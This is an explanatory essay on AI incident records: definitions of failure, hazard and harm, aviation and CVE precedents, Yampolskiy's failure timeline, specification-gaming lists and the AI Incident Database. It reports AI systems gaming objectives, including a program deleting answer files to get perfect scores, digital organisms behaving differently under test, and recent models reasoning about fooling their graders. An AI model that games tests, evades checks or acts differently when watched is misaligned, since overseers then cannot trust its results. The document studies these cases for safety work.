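# From Lists of AI Failures to Databases of AI Harm

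## What counts as a failure, an incident, a hazard and a harm

AI incident records are public collections of events in which an artificial intelligence system went wrong or contributed to harm. Researchers began compiling them in the 2010s as informal lists, mostly of systems that had failed at their task. Larger databases appeared from 2020, and their editors select events for harm instead. Because a system can fail without hurting anyone, or hurt people while working as its makers intended, an event that belongs in one record may not belong in another. A record's *inclusion rule* is the test for whether an event gets in.

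An early list of AI failures, the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), covers 1959 to 2016. (The second author is a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) In 2019, Catherine Olsson tweeted about keeping a list. By 2020, Roman Lutz had a list on GitHub, and Patrick Hall had an incident tracker there as part of a longer guide to machine learning.

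Three larger records followed. The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 under Sean McGregor, with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies and nonprofits. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, had put online by 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, started its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023 and published the accompanying definitions in May 2024.

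### One robot, three crossings

Take a delivery robot that carries groceries along the edge of the road and has to stop at pedestrian crossings. At one crossing the paint has worn away, so the robot's camera software doesn't recognize the crossing and the robot drives straight through.

Suppose a grocery delivery robot makes the same software mistake three times, and the outcome depends on who is nearby. The first time, the street is empty and the groceries arrive. This is an *AI failure*, meaning that an AI system did not do what its makers designed it to do or what people expected of it. It harms no one, and quite possibly no one notices. The second time, a woman is stepping off the curb, and a bystander pulls her clear. The third time, there is no bystander, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her wrist.

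The broken wrist is *realized harm*, meaning damage that has happened to people, property, institutions or the environment. It would count as an AI incident in any of the three databases. The rescue is a near miss, which the AI Incident Database counts as an incident and calls *near harm*. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) instead classifies near misses as *AI hazards*, events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The empty crossing is harder to classify. Calling it a near miss is a stretch because nobody was near, but the same flaw later breaks a wrist.

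That flaw also existed before any robot left the depot. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the sequence into a hazard (software that can't see worn paint), then a situation (the robots go out onto streets with worn paint), then a near miss or a harm event. Their "hazard" is a condition of the system, so it is narrower than the OECD's, which also includes events. The AI Incident Database uses *issue* for an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Anyone comparing records has to check which definitions each source uses.

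Near misses matter partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. These figures come from healthcare, and the ratio for AI could be quite different. But if it is even roughly similar, a record of injuries alone will miss most of the chances the robot's engineers had to find the flaw.

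Harm can also occur without a failure. In early 2024, news broke that fraudsters had used a deepfake video call, with AI-generated likenesses of a company's staff, to persuade an employee to send them money. Wei and Heim put the loss at $25.6 million. This is *misuse*, harm caused by a person who intentionally uses an AI system to cause or assist it. A list of failures has no reason to include this case, because the video software worked well.

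Harm can also occur when nothing fails and nobody intends it. A delivery robot that waits on a curb ramp, as programmed, can leave a wheelchair user stuck in traffic. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who trains a model on proprietary material, and so may infringe copyright before the system is in wide use. Their definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so harm can count even if the system doesn't malfunction.

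At the other extreme, some failures hurt nobody. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline includes both a Go program of world-champion strength that lost a game in 2016 and a patrol robot that collided with a child the same year. Both meet their test because each system failed at something its designers wanted it to do. On the most extreme reading, they wrote, any software with an "if statement" is a narrow form of AI and all its bugs are AI failures, so the list could grow almost without end. Requiring harm narrows the list, but the boundary is still imprecise. Perset and Aranda count both physical injuries and damaged reputations, and a damaged reputation is much harder to establish than a broken wrist, which a doctor can confirm.

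### The aviation model

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) names aviation's accident records and a numbered list of software weaknesses as inspirations for the AI Incident Database. Aviation investigators record events, while the software list includes flaws whether or not anything has happened because of them.

Aviation rules classify events by how they ended. *Annex 13* (2024), issued by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, is the international standard for investigating air accidents. It defines an accident as an occurrence in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". A serious incident is one that carried a high probability of an accident. According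 to a note, the difference between it and an accident "lies only in the result". If the same rules applied to delivery robots, the broken wrist would be an accident, the rescue a serious incident and the empty crossing an incident.

The dividing line is serious harm, and the threshold is fairly high. An injury qualifies if, for instance, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or breaks a bone other than a finger, toe or nose. A bruised passenger leaves the event on the incident side. McGregor illustrates the distinction with a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them on the way. (Strictly, the burns have to be second- or third-degree, or cover more than 5% of the body.)

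In aviation, an "incident" is an event that stopped short of serious harm, but the OECD uses "AI incident" for an event in which harm occurred. A reader who assumes the aviation meaning will mistake the OECD's counts of harmful events for counts of events that avoided serious harm.

Aviation also requires operators to report some events that harm no one. In the US, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of a flight-control malfunction, an in-flight fire, or the loss of information from more than half of certain cockpit displays. An airline must also give immediate notice if one of its planes lands on the wrong runway, even if everyone on board is unhurt and unaware of the mistake. Because the rules list these events individually,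 nobody has to decide whether a particular one could plausibly have caused harm.

The other half of the model is how it treats blame. ICAO makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The US also has a voluntary channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it and does not regulate airlines, so pilots and controllers have less to fear from reporting. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

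It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. McGregor credits shared records with much of aviation's improvement, and notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. But better safety systems and training also contributed to that decline, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the records. When US railroads copied NASA's voluntary scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Flying is also one activity with a well-defined setting, whereas people use AI for almost anything. The database's editors acknowledge this difficulty in *Defining an "AI Incident"*. Because there is no agreed definition of AI or of the harms it may cause, they accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows over time.

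The aviation model also influences which causes people look for. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces to aviation the AI Incident Database's implicit emphasis on technical problems as the cause of failure. This emphasis suits the robot at the crossing but fits the deepfake call poorly, since an engineer inspecting the video software would find nothing to repair. Near-miss reports provide most of the raw material in aviation, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

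### The CVE model

McGregor's second inspiration is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, from computer security. David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, proposed the list in January 1999, and it opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Each entry gives one publicly disclosed software vulnerability a number, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

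The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A weakness can therefore get a CVE number before anyone has exploited it, but a bug with no security impact should not qualify. A flaw that lets a stranger take over the delivery robot's steering would qualify even if nobody had tried it. The robot's inability to see worn paint would not qualify unless an attacker could exploit it.

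The two models also differ in what they count. Suppose 500 robots share the steering flaw and attackers use it to run down three people. An aviation-style database would record three accidents. CVE would add one entry, because it counts flaws. Under its rules, the people assigning numbers consider whether two apparent flaws could be fixed independently. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

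A list of weaknesses grows when people search harder, so a fourfold rise in entries is not evidence of a fourfold rise in harm. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* tracker shows 4,275 new CVE entries in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. A large jump coincided with Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own and that selected partners were using to harden their software. Changes in reporting practice also add entries. In 2024 the Linux project gained the authority to number its own flaws and began issuing entries for thousands of bug fixes. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argued in *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) that the growth partly reflects better visibility and broader coverage. The security vendor Trend Micro reported in *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* that the share of entries attackers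 actively exploit has stayed well under 1%.

McGregor took the numbering system from CVE. Each incident in the AI Incident Database has an identifier that others can cite, and the editors group separate reports of the incident under it. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports when McGregor described it. The inclusion rule came from aviation: an event must have caused harm, or very nearly caused it, to receive a number.

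### What a record is for

McGregor built the database to prevent AI failures from recurring. In one of the paper's scenarios, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children searches the database and finds incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. A database with this purpose works best with a broad rule for what to include. A robot's failure to stop at an empty crossing is as instructive as one that breaks someone's wrist, provided someone records why the robot didn't stop. Whose fault it was hardly matters, and asking may discourage people from reporting.

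A record meant for assigning responsibility needs nearly the opposite: harm that has happened, a victim, and a company or person who can answer for it. A failure at an empty crossing gives nobody a claim for compensation. Misuse belongs in such a record too, since the fraudsters behind a deepfake call are responsible for the fraud. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report.

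Reporting rules meant to ensure accountability also need precise wording, because the people who must report have a reason to look for loopholes. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

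A government deciding whether to regulate delivery robots or deepfakes first needs evidence that covers misuse and ordinary use as well as malfunction, in terms that mean the same thing in different countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* presents the monitor as this sort of evidence base, which can help show which applications need regulatory attention. Potential harm matters here as well as actual harm, and labels can keep the two separate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that users can filter the monitor to show incidents, hazards or both.

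However, a broad rule only helps if editors learn about the events. The monitor draws on news coverage, and the OECD accepts in *AI Incidents* that events reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all events. A robot that runs an empty crossing at night doesn't make the news, even if the definition of a hazard covers it.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wanted to forecast AI failures, and predicted from their timeline that these would become more frequent and more severe as systems became more capable. Harmless failures are useful for forecasting because some are *precursors*, minor events that share part of their cause with a possible severe one. The forecaster also needs the inclusion rule to stay the same from year to year, or a change in editorial policy will look like a change in the failures themselves. Turning a count into a rate requires a measure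 of *exposure*, the amount of use over which the events occurred. Twenty collisions in a year would be alarming for a fleet of 50 robots but unremarkable for a fleet of 50,000. Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles, which is how McGregor could quote an 81-fold improvement. McGregor hoped that researchers would use the AI Incident Database to follow trends in areas such as policing. An early search for "policing" returned 14 incidents, but no one could calculate a rate from them without knowing how much the police were using AI.

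## Yampolskiy's timeline and the other early lists of AI failures

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published on AI safety every year since 2011 when he wrote up his timeline in October 2016. The timeline fills about a page of a paper that is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He uses it to argue that AI systems keep failing and that nobody should expect more powerful ones to be different.

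Yampolskiy and Spellchecker have three rules for including a failure. It has to be a failure of the intelligence that the designers meant the system to show, because most failures that the media blame on AI turn out to have another cause. It has to be the first of its kind, so later repeats are left out even if they happen every year. And it can't be intentional or the result of hacking, which would exclude deepfake fraud and other misuse.

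None of the rules mentions harm. The last column of this table classifies the sixteen entries by the definitions of realized and near harm given earlier. These classifications are not Yampolskiy's, and some are debatable.

| Year | What went wrong | Harm, near harm or neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, fails on real-world problems | Neither |
| 1982 | Eurisko, a program for making discoveries, discovers how to cheat | Neither |
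| 1983 | A Soviet early-warning system reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening | Near harm: the duty officer doubted the alarm |
| 2010 | Stock-trading software causes a "trillion dollar" flash crash | Harm: financial losses |
| 2011 | A digital assistant told "call me an ambulance" starts calling its user Ambulance | Neither |
| 2013 | An image-recognition network sees objects in pictures of noise | Neither |
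| 2015 | An automatic email responder writes inappropriate replies | Neither |
| 2015 | A factory robot grabs and kills a man | Harm: death |
| 2015 | Google's photo software labels Black people as gorillas | Harm: racial insult |
| 2015 | The filter on YouTube Kids lets inappropriate videos through | Harm: children see them |
| 2016 | Software that predicts reoffending shows racial bias | Harm: unfair risk scores |
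| 2016 | Computer-controlled ships in a video game acquire superweapons | Neither |
| 2016 | A security robot collides with a child | Harm: injury |
| 2016 | A Go program of world-champion strength loses a game | Neither |
| 2016 | A self-driving car has a deadly accident | Harm: death |
| 2016 | Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, becomes abusive | Harm: abuse of users |

Half of the entries involve harm, one involves near harm and seven involve neither. Only three include a bodily injury. In the other five harmful cases, the harm is to someone's money, dignity or fair treatment, or comes from what children saw on a screen. An editor with a narrower definition of harm might exclude several of these, but the editors of the AI Incident Database did not, and they made the YouTube Kids case their incident 1.

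The rules are hard to apply, and the timeline arguably breaks each of them. The superweapons come from *Elite: Dangerous*, a space game in which players began to meet ships with weapons that its designers had never made, such as a rail gun that fired as fast as a pulse laser. The game's community manager, Zac Antonaci, attributed this to a networking fault that let the ships merge the statistics of different weapons. The story also appeared in *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, a list on the internet forum LessWrong, where a commenter traced it to a post by one of the game's programmers and concluded that the ships had not learned anything. A press roundup in the AI Incident Database also attributes the weapons to a bug. If a bug was the cause, the rule about intended intelligence should have excluded the case.

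Yampolskiy and Spellchecker exclude old industrial accidents because, they say, the robots' intelligence did not cause them. A footnote gives the example of Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker whom a robot killed in 1981. It is hard to see why his death doesn't count but the one at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 does. If both count, the 2015 death wasn't the first. Including Tay also seems to conflict with a rule against intentional causes, since some Twitter users had set out to make the chatbot abusive.

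These slips hardly matter in a set of illustrations, but they become more of a problem when someone counts the entries, because all three questionable cases fall in 2015 and 2016.

### From sixteen failures to superintelligence

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw a "simple generalization" from the list: an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. They concede that this may seem trivial, but they use it to predict that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not, and a robot explorer on Mars will fall into a crater.

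They then turn to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can switch between domains as people do. They describe AGI as a superset of all narrow systems. They argue that it will therefore have all of those systems' failures, more complicated ones that arise when narrow failures combine, and new "super-failures" that could threaten humanity's existence. This is the basis for their forecast that the frequency and severity of failures will rise in proportion to AI capability.

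The generalization about X is close to a mathematical truism. Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing on each use. Its chance of getting through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. This is true of any such system, whether or not it uses AI. But it depends on *p* staying constant. A system whose yearly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year has about an 81% chance of never failing.

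Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rule out that second system. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" holds that every security system will eventually fail, and if yours hasn't, "just wait longer". No observation could count against this. The theorem also leaves out how often a system fails and how badly, which is most of what a designer or regulator would want to know. The Go program AlphaGo is on the timeline for losing one game of a match it won 4–1, though the paper's introduction lists that victory among the great advances in AI.

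The inference to AGI is weaker. A general system could do everything a narrow program does without doing it the same way or making the same mistakes, some of which come from the program's narrowness. The assistant that called its user Ambulance failed because it understood little beyond the form of the sentence, and a system with a broader understanding of emergencies would be less likely to make that mistake. The other half of the claim, that general systems will fail in new ways, is easier to accept. A program that misreads an email does more damage if it then moves money based on the misreading.

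The remaining claim, about frequency and severity, rests on what Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call the timeline's "exponential trend". A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. The timeline's running total took 23 years to go from one entry to two, another 28 to reach four, another five to reach eight and about one more to reach sixteen. Ten of the entries date from 2015 or 2016, and there are none between 1983 and 2010. If the total had kept doubling at its final pace, it would have passed 1,000 in 2022.

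The entries probably bunch together because people remember recent events more easily. Yampolskiy's Facebook and Twitter contacts supplied examples, according to the paper's acknowledgments, and most of the entries cite news sites. In 2016, someone asked for an AI failure would have been much more likely to think of Tay than of a spam filter that lost an important letter in 2003.

Even if people's memories were perfect, the rule of listing only first occurrences would make the count a poor measure of how often AI fails. Under that rule, the list includes the first patrol robot to hit a child but would omit the next 500. The list grows when AI goes wrong in a new way, which tends to happen when companies put AI to new uses. It also grows faster if the person keeping it divides failures into narrower kinds. For example, AlphaGo's loss is a new kind of failure only if it is counted separately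 from the board games computers had been losing for decades.

A later version shows how much the apparent trend depends on who collects the examples and when. In July 2020 Yampolskiy reprinted the argument on the website Mind Matters as *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, with a list of twenty entries. The additions are a 1977 story-writing program that produced the wrong stories, a 2015 medical system that classed patients with asthma as lower risk, and two systems from 2016: an AI beauty contest judge that marked down dark-skinned contestants and a program that won a game without finishing the course. A link leads to further examples elsewhere, but nothing on the list itself dates from after 2016, so treating it as data would suggest that AI stopped failing in new ways for nearly four years while its use was spreading.

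The reprint still describes the trend as exponential, and adds that the timeline implicitly points to events such as the "AI Winter", when interest in the field collapsed. That collapse could explain some of the gap after 1983, but not all of it, because by the early 2000s spam filters, chess programs and speech recognition were in everyday use and failing regularly.

Severity does not rise along the timeline either. The gravest entry, judged by what might have followed, is the false nuclear alarm of 1983, which came from a system far less capable than AlphaGo. The alarm was so dangerous because of what the system was connected to.

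The prediction could still be right even though the argument for it is bad, and evidence from recent models supports part of it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviewed cases in which models scored well by doing something their developers did not want. More capable models did this in more sophisticated ways, and the worst cases were coordinated cyberattacks. The studies had conflicting results on whether more capable models also did it more often. Yampolskiy had already widened his original claim by 2021. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, he and Robert Williams linked accidents to how widely AI is used as well as how capable it is, because wider use means more exposure and so more failures.

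### "Learning from failure is not an option"

Yampolskiy thinks the problem is urgent because engineers will eventually be unable to learn from AI failures. When a cybersecurity system fails, someone loses money or privacy, or perhaps a life, but the engineers get another chance. He considers the failures of narrow AI similarly moderate. A single failure of a superintelligent system, however, could be an existential catastrophe, so "learning from failure is not an option". He doesn't expect testing to help much either. Companies find bugs in ordinary software by letting advanced users try an almost-finished version, but he thinks this would be a bad idea with a superintelligence because only one test run would ever be possible.

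Yampolskiy introduces the failures with the warning that those who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, but a few pages later he says no one will be able to learn from the failure that matters most. These claims are compatible if the sixteen entries serve as a warning. Engineers can't use them to work out how to fix a superintelligence, but the entries might persuade people to stick with narrow AI, which Yampolskiy believes could deliver most of the benefits without the danger.

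The argument also treats control of a superintelligence as all or nothing. But a system could be far more capable than anything on the timeline and still fail in a way that people survive and study. If capability grows gradually, there should be many such failures before the fatal one. Yampolskiy's argument holds only if the last step is so different that nothing learned from the earlier failures applies to it. He gives reasons for thinking so, for example that a system may lose its original values as it keeps modifying itself, but none of them comes from the list.

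The journal *Foresight* published a later version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), online in November 2018. It lists Yampolskiy as the sole author and no longer credits the spelling checker. The abstract keeps most of the old one, including the forecast, but adds that the paper is a "first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures". This change is important because there is little point in counting the entries in a data set unless they were all selected in the same way, while an illustration only has to be real. The claim to be first was also doubtful by late 2018, since the 2016 paper had cited the LessWrong list and several more lists had come out after it.

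### Lists of misbehaving experiments

Yampolskiy's timeline lists a program that cheated in a laboratory within a few lines of a death on the road. Most other people who kept lists between 2015 and 2020 collected either experiments in which a system did something absurd or products that hurt or threatened people.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) helps to explain the split. Raji and Dobbe observed that AI safety researchers usually thought of a failure as a system departing unexpectedly from its designers' intent. After analyzing real cases, they concluded that this vocabulary covered some of the problems, but that a full account would have to include the social setting as well as the technology. A safety researcher would want the delivery robot on a list if its software had learned in simulation to collect a reward for stopping at crossings by shuttling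 back and forth over the same one, while a disability campaigner would want it there if it blocked curb ramps exactly as programmed. Laws and codes of ethics often respond to past failings, which the University of Oxford's *When AI Goes Bad*, an unfinished page of case studies, gives as a reason to pay attention to which events people class as failings.

The LessWrong list, which dates from 2015, has six entries. They were chosen loosely, as past examples to "motivate thought" about how AI might misbehave. In one, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and rewarded it whenever it got closer. They did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to circle near the start and collect the reward repeatedly. In another, a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

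Yampolskiy's timeline also includes a 1982 case of cheating by Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and scored each one's worth. Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko, noticed that one new rule's score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule was finding the highest-scoring concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

Readers added stories in the comments. One had used a program to draw up a school timetable that would keep students from having to walk between two buildings a kilometer apart. The person entering the distances forgot the cafeteria, so the program treated it as zero meters from everywhere and "teleported" the students through it. Other commenters tried to find the source of a famous story about a neural network that was meant to spot tanks in photographs but learned to recognize the weather. They got no further than an anecdote by Marvin Minsky,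 one of the founders of AI, and some suspected the story was a legend. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use the same story, which they call "frequently cited", as their example of a system learning the wrong thing.

Researchers in digital evolution had been swapping stories like these for decades. In their experiments, a computer generates a population of candidate designs and scores each one with a formula called a fitness function. It then copies the best designs with small random changes and repeats this, often for many generations. Designs that score well spread through the population, even if they aren't what the experimenter intended.

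For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32. The contributors had to give first-hand accounts and became co-authors. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. In another experiment, a program scored candidate software by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring program with nothing to compare, so it gave every candidate a perfect score.

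The most elaborate case is Charles Ofria's. He was studying how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria had been feeding the same inputs to every organism in the test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. After he changed the inputs to match normal conditions, the organisms evolved to use their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria finally tracked each family line in the main environment and removed any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

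Ofria knew exactly what had happened because he could rerun the experiment. The press reports behind Yampolskiy's timeline seldom allow such a check. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits", so it can't show how common the problem is, although they think the field's most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what experimenters asked for and what they wanted. Two of the collection's four categories cover results that exceeded expectations and designs that resembled ones in nature, rather than failures. Because the collection is a published paper, it is also closed to new entries, and nobody has to keep it up to date.

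Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, built the list that other people now use. By early 2018 the research group AI Impacts had published a short page, *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), which it described as highly incomplete. That April, Krakovna combined the scattered examples she could find into one spreadsheet and added a form for new submissions. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post announcing the spreadsheet, credits the writer Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and others for examples. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a later LessWrong post about Lehman and colleagues' collection, now has a note directing readers to Krakovna's list.

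The list has a narrower rule than its predecessors and covers only specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark. An entry has to be clearly a hack, so a robot that just walks badly doesn't qualify. Krakovna's standard example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained a program to maximize its score. The program went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. By its 2020 reprint, Yampolskiy's timeline also included a case that sounds very much like this one.

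One reader of Krakovna's blog objected that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest that the system knows what the user wants and chooses to do something else. The objection was fair in 2018, since the boat program maximized a score without any concept of a race. It is less fair now, because Rogero describes recent models that reason in writing about how to fool the program grading them.

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna said there were over 70 examples of specification gaming and called the evidence for it strong. The examples are strong evidence that the behavior exists in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often it happens, because nobody submits experiments that went to plan. The list is still in use. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* has a copy of Krakovna's page from March 2026 that still includes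 the submission form, and people on LessWrong were linking to the announcement as late as July.

### Lists of harmful applications

David Dao started the list *Awful AI* in about 2018 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit files. The list is meant to track "current scary usages of AI" and raise awareness of misuse. It has eight categories, including discrimination, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the first four contain 46 entries. Three of the cases are also on Yampolskiy's timeline: Tay, the "gorillas" label and COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

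Most of the rest would fail Yampolskiy's test, because the systems work. They include Chinese cameras that pick out Uyghurs and software that can recognize people by their walk. The entry on DeepGestalt describes it as accurate at identifying some rare genetic disorders from a photograph of a face. The worry is that employers and insurers could use it to turn people away, so the harm is potential. Other entries describe harm that a court has confirmed. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights.

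An entry in *Awful AI* is usually a product or a practice, not an event. "Deep Fakes" gets one entry, however many frauds people commit with them. Comparing the list's total of 46 with Yampolskiy's sixteen or Krakovna's 70 therefore doesn't show which problem is bigger. The entries also tend to give little detail about causes, sometimes because outsiders can't find them out. According to the COMPAS entry, the manufacturer won't disclose how the program works, so nobody outside the company could work out the causes of its behavior as Ofria did with his organisms.

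The list also had gaps by its own standards. In *Awful AI is a curated list to track current scary usages*, a post to an Italian mailing list, Giacomo called an early version interesting but partial because it left out all the autonomous robots that had killed people. The list's early introduction described AI as unfair and easy to attack. The current one adds that AI is "notoriously difficult to control", a complaint that would fit in Yampolskiy's paper.

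*Awful AI* is still online but changes slowly. According to *daviddao / awful-ai* on the software index Ecosyste.ms, 19 people had made 70 edits by mid-2024. By March 2026 the total was 76. The number of AI products that someone might reasonably call scary grew greatly between those dates, so the list is a poor guide to recent harms.

Catherine Olsson kept lists of both sorts. In *Wired*, Simonite (2018) described her as a Google researcher who contributed to Krakovna's list and also kept a "private zoo of AI bugs." "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant," she told him. But the cases McGregor credits to her in the AI Incident Database are from outside the laboratory. In incident 36, for example, a system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus.

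Roman Lutz and Patrick Hall compiled their lists as practitioners. Lutz, who worked in technology, called his "Learning from the past to create Responsible AI". Hall worked in legal practice, according to McGregor, and his tracker is part of a guide to interpretability, the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable. The guide is a sensible place for a record of models that went wrong, because readers would find it while looking for ways to check a model.

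McGregor called these efforts, and the list that Charlie Pownall kept, admirable but found them hard to use. A developer who wanted to know whether a similar product had failed before would have to page through lists of links. None of the lists was comprehensive, and each represented one person's view of what a failure was. Yampolskiy, Olsson, Hall and Pownall all later contributed incidents to McGregor's database. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the database's launch, cited the 2010 flash crash, also in Yampolskiy's timeline, as an example of the "dire consequences" of AI failures.

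## The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of what had gone wrong. The Partnership on AI was his first backer, and the database opened to the public in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that he and others founded to maintain the database, was recruiting its first staff in March 2022 and still runs it.

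Companies and civil society groups both sit on the Partnership's board, and McGregor wrote in the founding paper that members' views were often diametrically opposed. He designed the database so that they would not have to agree. Editors attach several reports to an incident, so readers can compare, for example, reports that blame the Boeing 737 MAX's technology with reports that blame people. Outside groups can run their own classification schemes on the site without reconciling them. But everyone has to use the same rule for which incidents to include, and the editors have rewritten it more than once.

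### What came over from the early lists

The founding paper thanks eleven submitters by name, including Yampolskiy, Olsson, Hall and Pownall, who had all kept earlier lists. The AI Incident Database's *About* page also names Roman Lutz as someone who has contributed a large number of incidents. Hall also sits on the board.

Incident 1, the YouTube Kids case, came from Yampolskiy, according to McGregor's reference list. The matching entry in the timeline by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mentions only "adult content filtering software" that failed in 2015, but its footnote cites a *Wall Street Journal* blog post about YouTube Kids from May 19, 2015. The AI Incident Database's *YouTube* page gives incident 1 the same date, so the two entries almost certainly describe the same event.

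The flash crash also carried over from the timeline to the database. The About page uses a crash caused by a trading algorithm as one of its three examples of an incident, although the figure there is billions of dollars and the timeline's is a trillion. A press roundup in the archive covers the superweapons from *Elite: Dangerous*. The editors later worked out rules that determine whether the rest of the timeline would qualify today, and most of its harmless failures probably would not.

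In their October 2016 timeline paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that employee-screening software would be systematically biased. The database includes an example, Incident 37, which involves an experimental hiring tool that Amazon reportedly trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The database's *Enterprise AI systems* page dates the incident to August 10, 2016. If that date is right, the prediction had come true two months before they made it, but Reuters didn't report on the tool until 2018.

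### Alleged harm, issues and variants

McGregor's founding paper treated an event as an AI incident if AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped write the first criteria. Within two years, the review queue had filled with reports that did not meet the definition but that the editors wanted to keep.

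*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) illustrates the problem with a case from the queue. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case of the software misidentifying a Palestinian before accepting the reports as an incident.

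They could have argued that the system did harm even when it worked, by affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But the database also required that the harm would not have occurred without the AI. If the security forces removed the cameras, human guards would still run the checkpoint, and Palestinians might well say that the harms remained. So this argument might fail too, and they would then have to reject nine reports about a system that could plausibly hurt many people.

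McGregor and colleagues proposed a separate tier, called issues, for such reports. The tier also covers harm that nobody has detected yet. At a checkpoint, for example, guards might detain the wrong person without anyone outside learning that software was the reason. If someone later documented a misidentification, the editors could create an incident and attach the reports to it.

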